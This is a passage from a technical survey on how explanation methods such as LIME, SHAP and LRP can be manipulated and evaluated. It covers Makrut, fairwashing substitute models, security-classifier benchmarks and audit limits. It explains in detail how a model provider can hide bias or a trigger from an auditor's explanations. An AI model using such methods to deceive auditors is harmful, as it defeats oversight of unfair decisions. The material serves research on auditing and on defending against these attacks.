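The model of Slack and colleagues has a conspicuous structure, with a detector and two separate rules. *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* (Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) presents Makrut, an attack on LIME that works differently. LIME fits its linear model to the attacked model's probabilities, which can change without changing the predicted class, and Makrut exploits this.

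For example, suppose an image has two patches and the model predicts "cat" whenever patch A is visible, whether or not patch B is visible too. The table shows the probability of "cat" for an unmanipulated model and a manipulated one.

| Visible patches | Honest model | Manipulated model | Predicted class (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 | 0.99 | cat |
| A only | 0.90 | 0.51 | cat |
| B only | 0.10 | 0.49 | not cat |
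| Neither | 0.10 | 0.01 | not cat |

With equal weights for all four queries, LIME gives the honest model scores of 0.80 for A and 0 for B. For the manipulated model, the scores are 0.50 and 0.48, so B seems almost as important as A, although both models predict the same class for every query. The provider cannot make A score lower than B without changing a predicted class, because "A only" must stay above 0.5 and "B only" below it. To hide A completely, he has to change the predicted class for some queries, and nobody will notice this if the model is tested only on real images.

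Hegde and colleagues use Makrut to make all of a model's explanations uninformative, hide the decisive features of an unfair model, and produce a chosen explanation when an input contains a trigger. According to Noppel, the work also covers SHAP and RISE, tables as well as images, and attacks carried out only by poisoning the training data. In *Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2023) had already used triggers to control white-box explanations.

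Hegde and colleagues stress that users cannot trust black-box explanations even if they can verify that the answers come from the model in question. *ExpProof* (2025) presents a cryptographic protocol with which a provider can prove that it computed an explanation correctly from a confidential model, but the proof doesn't protect users if the provider trained that model to give innocuous explanations for biased predictions.

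## Criteria for judging explanation methods in security tasks

Users need more from an explanation method than resistance to manipulation. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, the Braunschweig group's study (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019, revised 2020), sets out six criteria for choosing a method in computer security and compares six methods on four security systems.

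### How security differs from image recognition

Most of the experiments described so far used photographs. A heatmap lets a person take in thousands of pixels at a glance, and a photograph stays valid if its pixels change slightly. Security data have neither advantage. A malware detector may use thousands of yes-or-no features, such as whether an app requests permission to send text messages. An analyst with many other alerts to handle has to read the relevant ones as a list. These features also cannot change slightly, because an app either requests a permission or does not. Careless changes to a program's code usually break the program.

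In security tasks, an attacker chooses some of the inputs. A malware author can look for files that make the explanation method fail, take too long or return misleading scores. A method that works on nearly all files may therefore still be unsafe.

Security systems also use several kinds of network, including recurrent networks, which process sequences such as program code. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Pattern Attribution do not support these, so Warnecke and colleagues left them out. They tested the gradient, Integrated Gradients, LRP, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA. LEMNA is a black-box explanation method from 2018, designed for security. It replaces LIME's single linear model with a weighted mixture of $K$ linear models:

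$$f(x)\approx\sum_{j=1}^{K}\pi_j\,(\beta_j\cdot x+\epsilon_j)$$

Here $\pi_j$ is the weight of model $j$, $\beta_j$ contains its coefficients and $\epsilon_j$ is normally distributed noise. For sequences, LEMNA also pushes the scores of neighbouring features towards each other.

### The six criteria

The first two criteria apply to explanations in any field, and Warnecke and colleagues added the other four for security.

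**Descriptive accuracy** measures whether the highest-scoring features matter to the prediction. One sets the $k$ highest-scoring features to zero and records the network's score for the class $c$ that it originally predicted:

$$\mathrm{DA}_k(x)=f_c\big(x\mid x_1=0,\dots,x_k=0\big)$$

One way to test an explanation is to remove the $k$ features it ranks as most relevant and measure the model's prediction score. The faster this score falls as $k$ grows, the better the explanation. LEMNA failed this test on DAMD, a detector of Android malware, where removing the features LEMNA ranked highest hardly lowered the score.

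A descriptively accurate map need not match an expert's view. In one example, C++ code uses `memmove` to copy 100 characters into a buffer with room for 50. LIME highlights this faulty command, whereas Integrated Gradients highlights an earlier one, `wmemset`, which LIME marks as evidence against a vulnerability. LIME's map fits the bug better, but the network may have recognised the vulnerability from something other than the bug. Removing the highlighted commands can test whether the network relied on them.

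**Descriptive sparsity** measures how far an explanation concentrates on a few features. One scales the scores to lie between −1 and 1, forms a normalised histogram $h$, and calculates the share of scores within a distance $r$ of zero, called the mass around zero:

$$\mathrm{MAZ}(r)=\int_{-r}^{r}h(s)\,ds$$

In a sparse explanation, this share is large even when $r$ is small. For a sample of the Android malware GoldDream, LRP gave 14 features a score above 0.2, few enough for an analyst to check, while LEMNA gave 2,048 features such a score.

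**Completeness** requires a usable explanation for every possible input. SHAP failed on a harmless Android app by giving every feature a score of zero. Integrated Gradients has an unrelated property of the same name, which means that its scores add up to the change in the output. Sarpong and Commey point out that some evaluations also test for that property, although methods designed to have it will pass trivially.

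**Run-to-run stability** requires the same explanation when the method runs again on the same input. If $T_i$ and $T_j$ are the sets of the $k$ highest-scoring features in two runs, their overlap is

$$\mathrm{IS}(i,j)=\frac{|T_i\cap T_j|}{k}$$

A method is stable if the overlap between runs is above $1-\epsilon$ for some small $\epsilon$. LEMNA failed this criterion on a PDF document, where some of the most relevant features in the first run received very little relevance in the second.

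**Efficiency** requires that an explanation not delay an expert's usual work. Warnecke and colleagues set no time limit, because the acceptable delay depends on the task. Their negative example is LEMNA, which took about an hour to explain the largest app in the DAMD data, which has 530,000 features.

**Robustness** requires that no adversarial perturbation can decouple the explanation from the prediction. LRP, for example, fails because the Berlin attack can make it produce the map of an unrelated photograph without changing the prediction. This criterion does not specify how much a map may change, unlike the formal definitions of robustness.

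### Six methods on four systems

Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt four published detectors.

| System | Task | Input | Data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Android malware | thousands of yes-or-no features | 129,013 apps | 98.0% |
| Mimicus+ | malicious PDFs | 135 yes-or-no features | 10,000 documents | 99.4% |
| DAMD | Android malware | the app's full sequence of instructions | 2,123 apps | 94.9% |
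| VulDeePecker | vulnerabilities in C and C++ code | 50 code tokens | 39,757 snippets | 90.8% |

The choice of method matters because the six methods often ranked different features as most relevant. On VulDeePecker, each method produced a different top ten. The next table shows their scores averaged over the four systems. The accuracy and sparsity columns give the areas under the $\mathrm{DA}_k$ and $\mathrm{MAZ}(r)$ curves, respectively.

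| Method | Accuracy (low is good) | Sparsity (high is good) | Complete | Overlap between runs | Seconds per input | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | no | 0.353 | 0.21 | weak |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | no | 0.289 | 180 | weak |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | no | 0.279 | 4.8 | weak |
| Gradient | 0.600 | 0.867 | yes | 1.000 | 0.005 | weak |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | yes | 1.000 | 0.30 | weak |
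| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | yes | 1.000 | 0.013 | weak |

The paper's own summary gives 0.05 seconds for LRP, but this is the sum of the times for the four systems.

Integrated Gradients and LRP lead in accuracy largely because of DAMD, where their areas were about 0.50 and those of the other four methods were between 0.86 and 0.98. On Drebin+ and Mimicus+, the plain gradient was as accurate as LRP. On VulDeePecker, LIME was the most accurate, but only slightly (0.571 against 0.574 for Integrated Gradients), so a user with a similar system gains little accuracy from access to the weights.

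The white-box methods have an overlap of 1 by construction, because they carry out the same calculation every time. None of the black-box methods reached 0.5 on any system:

| System | LIME | LEMNA | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 0.480 | 0.421 | 0.257 |
| Mimicus+ | 0.446 | 0.304 | 0.411 |
| DAMD | 0.040 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| VulDeePecker | 0.446 | 0.416 | 0.440 |

On DAMD, two runs of LIME shared an average of two of their top 50 features, and two runs of SHAP shared less than one. The settings probably contributed to this. LIME and LEMNA used 500 altered inputs per explanation, far too few to determine separate scores for hundreds of thousands of instructions. More altered inputs might make the explanations steadier but would take longer.

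Black-box methods also often failed to explain why an app was classified as harmless. They need altered inputs that fall in both classes, and Warnecke and colleagues found that 5% in the opposite class can be enough. Only 31% of the benign Drebin+ samples met this threshold. An appendix table lists 24.2%, but the 31% fits better with the same table's figure of 66.3% for all Drebin+ apps without a usable explanation, since about 96% of the apps are benign. The table also shows that 5.9% of the benign DAMD apps met the threshold. On every system, at least 94.8% of the malicious or vulnerable samples did.

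This imbalance arises because a few suspicious features make an app malicious. Switching them off makes it look harmless, but switching off harmless features rarely makes an app look malicious. An empty explanation for a harmless app is not entirely wrong. The app may be harmless because it lacks suspicious features, and a method that only switches features off cannot discover this. But an analyst who gets an empty explanation still does not know why the detector let a file through.

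LEMNA's run time depended heavily on input size. It averaged 2.6 to 6.1 seconds on three of the systems but 690 seconds on DAMD, where LIME took 0.74 seconds. These times exclude creating and classifying the altered inputs, so the black-box methods are slower in practice than the table shows.

### Which method to use

Warnecke and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients and LRP because these methods were the most accurate, produced sparse maps and never returned an empty or unstable explanation. They state in their summary that both take less than 50 milliseconds, but Integrated Gradients averaged 0.3 seconds and took 0.69 seconds on DAMD. Integrated Gradients is still fast enough for an analyst who looks at one alert at a time, but LRP is the better choice for explaining every file in a large collection.

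Both methods require the network's weights. Without them, a user can use LIME, the best of the black-box methods, or train a copy of the network on its outputs and explain the copy. Warnecke and colleagues tested the second option on Drebin+ and Mimicus+ by training copies with one, two and three layers and comparing the top ten LRP features of each copy with those of the original. The overlap was about 0.7 on Drebin+ and 0.55 on Mimicus+. On Drebin+, the copies' top features overlapped more with each other (about 0.85) than with the original's, so a user cannot confirm that copies explain the original correctly by comparing them with each other.

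They conclude that explaining a copy is better than using a black-box method, because the black-box method's top features overlapped less with those that LRP selected on the original network. This comparison favours the copies because it applies LRP to both networks and counts every departure from LRP as an error. A fairer test would remove the features that each approach selects and measure how far the original network's score falls. Explaining a copy also assumes that the user can query the original network without limit.

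### Artifacts in the training data

The explanations also showed that some of the detectors had learned peculiarities of their training data. On Mimicus+, features that count JavaScript elements strongly influenced the detector. Attackers often use JavaScript in malicious PDFs, and it appears in 88% of the malicious documents in this dataset but only 6% of the benign ones. Relying on it so heavily is still a weakness, because an attacker could avoid or disguise it. Other influential features, such as the number of boxes in US letter format, have no plausible connection with security.

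On Drebin+, the evidence for malware made sense. It included permission to send text messages, which some malware uses to run up charges with premium services. The evidence for harmless apps was weaker. For several, it consisted of the touchscreen feature, the launcher category and permission to use the internet, all of which are common in malware too. On VulDeePecker, many highlighted tokens were semicolons, brackets and equals signs. The system also cuts code off after 50 tokens, which sometimes removes an essential part.

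Warnecke and colleagues write that they found artifacts in all four systems, but the features they describe for DAMD are all sensible. In every sample of GoldDream, for instance, the explanations highlighted the same sequence of instructions, from a function that intercepts text messages and calls.

An odd explanation can come from the explanation method rather than from what the network has learned. On Mimicus+, Integrated Gradients ranked `pos_page_avg` among the main features indicating malice, although it is present in every malicious and benign document. A binary feature that is always present cannot help the network distinguish the two classes. If the baseline is all zeros, Integrated Gradients compares each document with one that lacks this feature, and no such document exists in the data. The feature then receives credit that belongs to the network's constant term. A high score is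 therefore more reliable evidence of an artifact when the feature's frequency also differs greatly between the two classes, as with JavaScript.

### Problems with removing features

Descriptive accuracy depends on what "removing" a feature means, as the lender's linear model from the first section shows. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline both give the applicant's map as (6, −3, 0.5), while SHAP gives (0, −1.5, −1.5). The table compares these scores with the change in the model's output when each feature alone is set to zero or to the average applicant's value.

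| Feature | Gradient × input | Change if set to zero | SHAP | Change if set to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| Debt | −3 | +3 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Years at address | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |

Each method predicts the change perfectly, except for the reversed sign, if the replacement value matches the method's baseline. SHAP misses the most important feature when the test sets features to zero, and gradient × input ranks a feature with no effect first when the test sets them to the average.

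Warnecke and colleagues removed features by setting them to zero, which may have favoured Integrated Gradients. But this cannot fully explain their results, because they describe LIME and SHAP as setting features to zero too, and both were less accurate than Integrated Gradients on three of the four systems.

Removing features also creates inputs that could not exist, such as an app that contacts a server but has no permission to use the internet. The training data contains no such apps, so the network's score may fall because the input is unfamiliar rather than because important information is missing. One remedy, ROAR, retrains the network on the altered inputs, but the test then evaluates the retrained network instead of the one in use.

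El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, studied feature attribution in systems that detect attacks in network traffic. Traffic data obey strict rules. For example, the longest packet in a connection cannot be shorter than the average one, and a connection that does not use TCP cannot have TCP flags. They proved that if two models agree on all inputs that obey the rules, then a method that queries only such inputs gives both models the same explanation. If even one influential query breaks the rules, the explanations can differ. The same holds for removal tests, so an explanation's accuracy score can depend on how the model treats traffic that never occurs.

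To measure the effect, they built versions of LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT that take the rules into account. Their version of LIME first picks a protocol, draws the other discrete values from real data, and then repairs each altered record so that it passes the implemented checks. They compared it with ordinary LIME on four datasets and three types of model, which makes twelve combinations:

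- In six combinations, ordinary LIME returned the same top features in every run. With the new version, the average overlap between runs in these six was only 0.575.
- In five combinations, the accuracy measure changed sign. This measure is the correlation between the scores of the top features and the change in the output when those features are set to their average. A positive value means that higher-scoring features have larger effects, and a negative value means the opposite.

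Stability thus depends on how a method creates its queries, and a method may be perfectly stable only because its queries hardly vary in ways that matter. El-Mahmoud and colleagues changed the sampling and added the repair step at the same time, so their results do not show which change had the effect. They also did not measure how often the average values in their own accuracy test break the rules.

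SHAP was the most accurate of the four methods on their neural network. Its ordinary version had an average correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.57 for Integrated Gradients. In the Braunschweig study, SHAP had been the least accurate of six methods. The change from zeros to averages may be one reason for the difference, as in the lender example, but the data and the networks were different too.

### Tests with randomised networks

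Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests that do not remove features. They reasoned that a map cannot explain what a network has learned if an untrained network would produce the same map, so the maps should change in both tests. In the first, they replace the network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compare the new maps with the original one. In the second, they shuffle the labels of the training data, train a new network until it has memorised the wrong labels, and compare its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

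The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed because its maps barely changed even when the whole network was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without a network. A person might well accept such a map as an explanation, since the outline of a bird is a plausible reason for the prediction "bird".

With Integrated Gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. However, the signs of the scores changed, so the correlation between the signed rankings dropped to zero almost immediately. The outline and the absolute ranking persisted because Integrated Gradients multiplies an average gradient by the input's difference from the baseline. Where that difference is zero, as in the black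 background of a handwritten digit, the score is zero whatever the network has learned.

This matters for the Braunschweig recommendation. An Android app has only a small fraction of the thousands of features in Drebin+. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline and LRP can both highlight only features that the app has. Even for a random network, they would therefore list the app's real permissions and functions, which an analyst could find convincing. The information about the network is in the signs and order of the features, so the analyst needs to check those.

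In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to using randomisation tests to rank explanation methods. They measured how covering parts of an image with a blurred copy affected the prediction. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP, which do badly in the randomisation test, clearly outperformed the gradient and Integrated Gradients by this measure.

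One flaw of the test is that noisy maps score well. The test often uses structural similarity, whose formula contains the covariance of the two maps. Two maps of random noise have a covariance of about zero, so they count as completely different and pass with an excellent score, although neither contains any information. Gradient maps of ReLU networks are noisy, which helps them pass.

The other reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves part of the network intact. We can write the network as $f(x)=g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower layers and $g$ is the upper ones. If $\phi$ does not respond to the surface of a lake in the background, $g(\phi(x))$ does not respond to it, even if $g$ is random. A faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation, so the two maps should be partly similar.

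Binder helped invent LRP and so has a stake in the outcome, but both arguments hold for any method. Neither is a defense of a method whose maps stay the same when every layer is random. Even that failure can depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests with pictures of several objects, only one of which determines the correct label. In these tests, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random network, so it passed.

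A randomisation test is useful for rejecting a method that ignores the network, but a better score does not mean that one method is more faithful than another. Descriptive accuracy also detects methods that ignore the network, provided the features are removed in a realistic way.

### Attacks on explanations of security classifiers

The Braunschweig study measured five of its criteria in experiments but based its robustness ratings on published attacks. All six methods received the lowest robustness rating, so robustness did not affect the recommendation. Slack and colleagues attacked only LIME and SHAP, but Warnecke and colleagues inferred that LEMNA is vulnerable too because it also relies on the model's outputs for altered inputs.

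High scores on the other criteria do not protect a method against forged explanations. Integrated Gradients and LRP did best overall, yet the Berlin group forged explanation maps for both. Determinism, speed and sparsity do not make forgery harder, and descriptive accuracy measures how a method performs on ordinary inputs rather than inputs an attacker has prepared.

The attacks on photographs may not work on security data, because they rely on tiny changes to many pixels. Warnecke and colleagues think an attacker could adapt them to yes-or-no features and program code, but say this needs more research.

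Kuppa and Le-Khac (2020), in *Black Box Attacks on Explainable Artificial Intelligence(XAI) methods in Cyber Security*, reported success with an attack on gradient-based explanations that does not need the network's weights. They tested it on three security datasets, both as a prediction-preserving attack and as a dual attack. Mia and Pritom (2025), in *Explainable but Vulnerable*, tried to reproduce the prediction-preserving version, writing their own code because the original was not available. They counted an attack as successful if the prediction stayed the same and the explanation came close to the target.

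Mia and Pritom attacked 50 samples from each of four datasets. None of the attacks succeeded on phishing, malware or network intrusion, and four of the 50 (8%) succeeded on fraudulent online shops. Kuppa and Le-Khac had reported a success rate of at least 97.5% on a malware dataset. Even in the successful case that Mia and Pritom show in detail, the ranking of the features hardly changed (a correlation of 0.975), and the attack had changed the length of a domain name to a fraction, which is impossible for a real domain name. The malware attacks took about 22 hours, or 27 minutes per sample.

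This failure shows that the attack is hard to repeat from its published description. It does not prove that the original result was wrong, because the code, data and networks were different. A second input attack, which used a genetic algorithm to alter numerical features, did little better. The rankings before and after the attack had correlations of 0.92 to 1, and some of the altered values were far outside the normal range.

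Attacks by someone who controls the model or the explanation process were much more successful in the same study:

- The method of Slack and colleagues hid the chosen feature in every combination of dataset and model that Mia and Pritom tried.
- Makrut reduced the average LIME score for failed logins in an intrusion detector from 0.35 to 0.14, which moved this feature from first to third place. The detector's F1 score fell from 82 to 77, so a customer who tested it carefully might have noticed. On the other datasets, the F1 score stayed about the same.
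- A third attack left the model alone and changed only the reference cases with which SHAP compares each input. It selects cases that make the sensitive feature look unimportant, while keeping the selection similar to the full data. Its effect was strongest on the versions of SHAP for linear models and deep networks.

For tabular security data, the evidence so far therefore suggests that the provider is a greater threat to explanations than an outsider who can only submit inputs. This evidence is thin because none of these studies tested an attack that searches only among valid inputs and directly targets the explanation. El-Mahmoud and colleagues attacked predictions and then repaired the altered records, which lowered the success rate of one standard attack from 63.7% to 51.5%. They leave attacks on explanations to future work.

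### Later comparisons of the methods

Fan, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Trust Your Explanations?*, compared LIME, SHAP, LEMNA and two methods that return rules, Anchor and LORE, on Android malware. As in the Braunschweig study, the methods disagreed. The average similarity between their top features was below 0.3 on every dataset. In one example, the permission to read text messages counted as evidence for malware with LIME and against it with SHAP.

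Fan and colleagues also measured stability, but defined it differently. They trained four nearly identical random forests, with 98, 99, 100 and 101 decision trees, and compared the explanations across the four models. LIME did best, with a similarity of around 0.85 on several datasets, while LEMNA averaged less than 0.4. LIME's score is surprisingly high, since two runs of LIME on a single Drebin+ network overlapped by only 0.48. The number of features may explain the difference, since Fan and colleagues used 295 and Drebin+ has thousands. If so, a user can make LIME considerably more stable by giving it fewer features to explain.

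*Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics for Interpretability, Trustworthiness, and Usability* (Bhusal, Shin and colleagues, 2023) tested nine methods on three other tasks: finding anomalies in system logs, predicting malware and detecting manipulated images. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT identified the relevant features better than LIME and SHAP, which supports the Braunschweig ranking. The paper also warns that a method can do well on numerical tests and still give high scores to features that experts consider irrelevant.

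### Do explanations help analysts?

None of the six criteria measures whether an analyst makes better decisions with an explanation than without one. The security experts whom Bhusal and colleagues interviewed found the explanations hard to use and often could not reconcile them with what they knew about the attacks. The Braunschweig group found a similar problem with VulDeePecker. Analysts read the source code, but the network processes abstract tokens that replace the size of a buffer with a placeholder, so an analyst may misinterpret a highlighted token.

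More favourable reports have come from the developers of new tools. *PROVEX* (2025) adds explanations to a system that traces attacks through the events on a computer. It highlights, for example, that a web server started a command shell for the first time. Its developers judged the explanations helpful from their own analysis and comments from peers, without a trial in which analysts worked on alerts. In the user study for *ContextBuddy* (2025), each participant examined 12 intrusion alerts and rated the explanations, but people can like an explanation that does not improve their decisions.

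*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) describes a study that measures decisions directly. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each sorted 16 simulated alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false alarms. Each participant used four styles of explanation, in varying order, and the researchers recorded accuracy, time, mental effort and trust. This design can show which style works best. The study would also need a group that sees the alerts without explanations to test whether explanations help at all. It would need to include some manipulated explanations to test whether analysts can detect a forgery.

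## Can an auditor rely on explanations of a model someone else controls?

An auditor who examines a lender's explanation map may reason that the map gives gender no weight, so the model does not use gender. Her conclusion depends on four premises:

- The map reflects how the model treats real applicants.
- The model she examines is the one that makes the decisions.
- Whoever computed the map followed the agreed method with the agreed settings.
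- The provider cannot tell her test cases from ordinary applications.

Her access determines which of these she can rely on.

| Premise | Provider hands over explanations | Auditor can only query the model | Auditor has the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map reflects the treatment of real applicants | she cannot check | can fail, as with models built to fool LIME and SHAP | can fail, as with networks retrained to forge gradient maps |
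| The examined model makes the decisions | she cannot check | can fail if another model answers her queries | can fail if the provider deploys different weights |
| The computation followed the agreed method | she cannot check | holds, because she computes the map | holds, because she computes the map |
| Test cases look like ordinary ones | fails, because the provider knows which cases it is explaining | can fail | the provider sees no queries, but the model itself may contain a detector |

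Even with full access to the weights, an auditor can therefore be sure only that the computation followed the agreed method. The Braunschweig group advises users without the weights to train a copy on the model's answers and explain the copy. This approach also assumes that the auditor gets the same answers as everyone else.

### Explanations from a substitute model

In a system manipulation, the provider makes decisions with one model and explains them with another. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, automated the search for a suitable second model. They imagine a group of people who complain about a company's decisions about them and demand an explanation. The company keeps using its unfair model but shows them a simple, fairer one that makes nearly the same decisions.

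Their algorithm, LaundryML, searches for rule lists, which are short sequences of if-then rules. It looks for lists $c$ with a low value of

$$(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{misc}(c)+\beta\,\mathrm{unfairness}(c)+\lambda K$$

Here $\mathrm{misc}(c)$ is the share of decisions on which the list and the real model differ, and $K$ is the number of rules. Unfairness is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. The algorithm returns many good lists, and the company can pick the most convenient one.

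Aïvodji and colleagues tested this on random forests that predicted either high incomes in US census data or reoffending among defendants in Florida. They then ran an auditing tool that ranks features by their influence on a model.

| Task | Gap, real model | Gap, rule list | Decisions matched | Rank of the sensitive feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% | gender, from 2nd to last |
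| Reoffending | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% | race, from 5th to 13th |

The auditing tool works as intended here, but it is applied to the wrong model. The match on reoffending is poor, since the rule list disagrees with the real model on a quarter of the people whose predictions it is supposed to explain. The 90.8% match on income is also less impressive than it looks, because a list that predicts a low income for everyone has no gap and still matches most of the real model's predictions.

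A single decision is much easier to explain. For each of 2,634 women with an unfavourable prediction, LaundryML found a rule list that made the same prediction for her and had no gender gap among people similar to her.

The rule lists matched slightly fewer decisions for people outside the complaining group, which might have helped an auditor expose the lists. However, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that fairwashed explanations also work for people outside the group, and even for other black-box models. They expect detection to be difficult in practice.

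### Detecting a substitute

*Washing The Unwashable* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) presents a test based on which errors the substitute makes. The auditor needs the decisions real users received and the ability to query the substitute. The users supply the decisions, so the company cannot adjust them for the audit.

Suppose the real model approves a share $p_a$ of group $a$. Let $T_a$ be the share of these approvals that the substitute reproduces, and $F_a$ the share of rejections that it turns into approvals. The substitute then approves $T_ap_a+F_a(1-p_a)$ of the group. If $T$ and $F$ are the same for both groups, the gaps of the two models are related by

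$$\mathrm{gap}_{\text{substitute}}=(T-F)\;\mathrm{gap}_{\text{real}}$$

An imperfect substitute with equal error rates therefore makes the model look fairer than it is, even if it was built in good faith. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that fairwashing is impossible to eliminate when the real model is unfair, but their proof covers only substitutes with equal error rates. One with unequal error rates can show the true gap or exaggerate it.

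A constructed example shows why the overall match is a poor test. Suppose a lender approves 50% of men and 30% of women.

| Men / women | Honest substitute | Fairwashed substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 50% / 34% | 42% / 39% |
| Decisions matched | 90% / 90% | 90% / 90% |
| Approvals reproduced ($T$) | 90% / 90% | 82% / 98% |
| Rejections turned into approvals ($F$) | 10% / 10% | 2% / 13% |

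Both substitutes match 90% of the decisions in each group, but the fairwashed one reduces the gap from 20 percentage points to 3. It does this by wrongly rejecting men and wrongly approving women. The test, FRAUD-Detect, measures this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two groups' rates, $C_a=(T_a,\,F_a,\,1-F_a,\,1-T_a)$:

$$C_{KL}=\sum_{j=1}^{4}C_{0,j}\,\log\frac{C_{0,j}}{C_{1,j}}$$

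This is 0 for the honest substitute and about 0.33 for the fairwashed one. The auditor raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues also considered a company that knows about the test and searches for the fairest substitute that passes it. On the COMPAS data, one real model had a gap of 0.214. With a threshold of 0.2, the company could present a substitute with no gap. At 0.1, the smallest gap it could achieve was 0.107. The researchers call the detector robust to such a company, but even at the stricter threshold the company could still hide half of the gap. An auditor could lower the threshold further, at the risk of accusing companies whose honest substitutes happen to make uneven errors.

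### One explanation at a time

FRAUD-Detect needs a substitute that covers a whole group, but a rejected applicant usually receives only an explanation of her own case. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares her to someone turned away from a nightclub. A bouncer who discriminates by skin colour will hide this and give a reason the person is likely to accept.

Le Merrer and Trédan deliberately set a strict requirement for the provider. Each explanation must state a reason that always leads to the same decision, such as a lender's "we reject everyone with an income below 3". An applicant can check that her income is below 3 and that the lender rejected her, but not whether the lender applies the rule to others.

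After making a discriminatory decision, a remote provider can construct a new model that ignores the protected features but makes the same decision for that applicant. It can then hide the discrimination by explaining the new model instead. Such a model always exists because it only has to match the original decision for one person. A single explanation from the provider therefore cannot rule out discrimination.

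Several explanations can contradict each other. If the lender approves a man with an income of 2.5, the reason it gave the woman was false. Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that an observer looking for such contradictions has little chance of finding one in practice. Contradictions are even harder to find with explanation maps, because a score of −3 for debt does not imply a rule about other applicants that another decision could contradict.

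### Limits that need no adversary

Maps can fail to support an auditor's conclusion even if everyone is honest. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a user can infer from a map how the model behaves near an input, for example whether a higher income would raise the score. The theorems cover methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, that have two properties: the scores add up to the change in the output, and the map of the sum of two models is the sum of their maps. If the class of possible models is rich enough, no such inference from these maps is more reliable in the worst case than a random guess.

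Two models with a single feature $z$ illustrate the problem. Let $f(z)=z$, and let $g$ rise with a slope of 2 until $z=0.75$ and then fall with a slope of 2. Both functions are 0 at $z=0$ and 1 at $z=1$. With a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients gives the feature a score of 1 at $z=1$ for both models. Yet raising the feature from 1 to 1.1 raises $f$ to 1.1 and lowers $g$ to 0.8.

The theorems concern the worst case and do not show that the maps of ordinary trained networks are usually misleading. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then testing it by running the model repeatedly.

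*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2023) proves the related result stated in its title. Suppose a lender approves values of at least 1 or at most −1, and applicants can change their value by no more than 1. An applicant at 0.1 needs a positive score, meaning she should increase her value, and an applicant at −0.1 needs a negative one. If the score changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere in between, and an applicant there gets no advice.

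### The dispute over post-hoc explanations

Every method discussed so far produces post-hoc explanations, meaning explanations of a model that has already been trained. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that such explanations are unsuitable when the provider and the recipient have conflicting interests. They reason that no explanation is uniquely correct, so even without using any of the attacks, a provider can choose one that nobody can contest. For the lender's linear model, the contribution of the applicant's income is the largest under gradient × input and zero under SHAP, so a lender who would rather not discuss income can choose SHAP and defend the choice.

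A regulator could remove much of this freedom by prescribing the method, baseline and settings, but the provider would then know which method to train its model against.

Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that providers should use models simple enough to need no separate explanation. A simple explanation that matched a complex model everywhere could replace it, so any explanation that cannot replace the model must be wrong somewhere. She also argues that interpretable models are often as accurate as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful features. A published rule list also helps in an audit, because applicants can apply the rules to themselves and compare the result with the decision they received.

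An auditor must check that a rule list makes the decisions itself, because the same kind of list is deceptive when it only stands in for another model. Aïvodji and colleagues built LaundryML on CORELS, an algorithm for finding optimal rule lists that Rudin, too, helped to develop. Interpretable models can also mislead when they do make the decisions. The lender who hid gender behind income and taxes used a linear model whose weights anyone could read.

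Noppel and Wressnegger are more optimistic and think robust explanations could become a working defence. If attackers could not control the explanation map, they could no longer hide an adversarial example or a backdoor from an analyst who inspects the map. The Karlsruhe group's experiments partly support this hope. Adversarial training almost completely prevented attackers from forging a chosen target map, but not from hiding a wrong prediction behind a normal one.

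Noppel and Wressnegger's position is compatible with that of Bordt, Finck and colleagues because the two concern different adversaries. A hospital can train its own network to resist outsiders who tamper with scans, but such training doesn't help a loan applicant if the lender itself wants to mislead her.

Developers are also working on tools that translate a large language model's internal activity into text. Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

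### Proving that an explanation was computed as agreed

Cryptography can replace some of the trust that an audit requires. *ExpProof* does this for LIME explanations of a confidential model:

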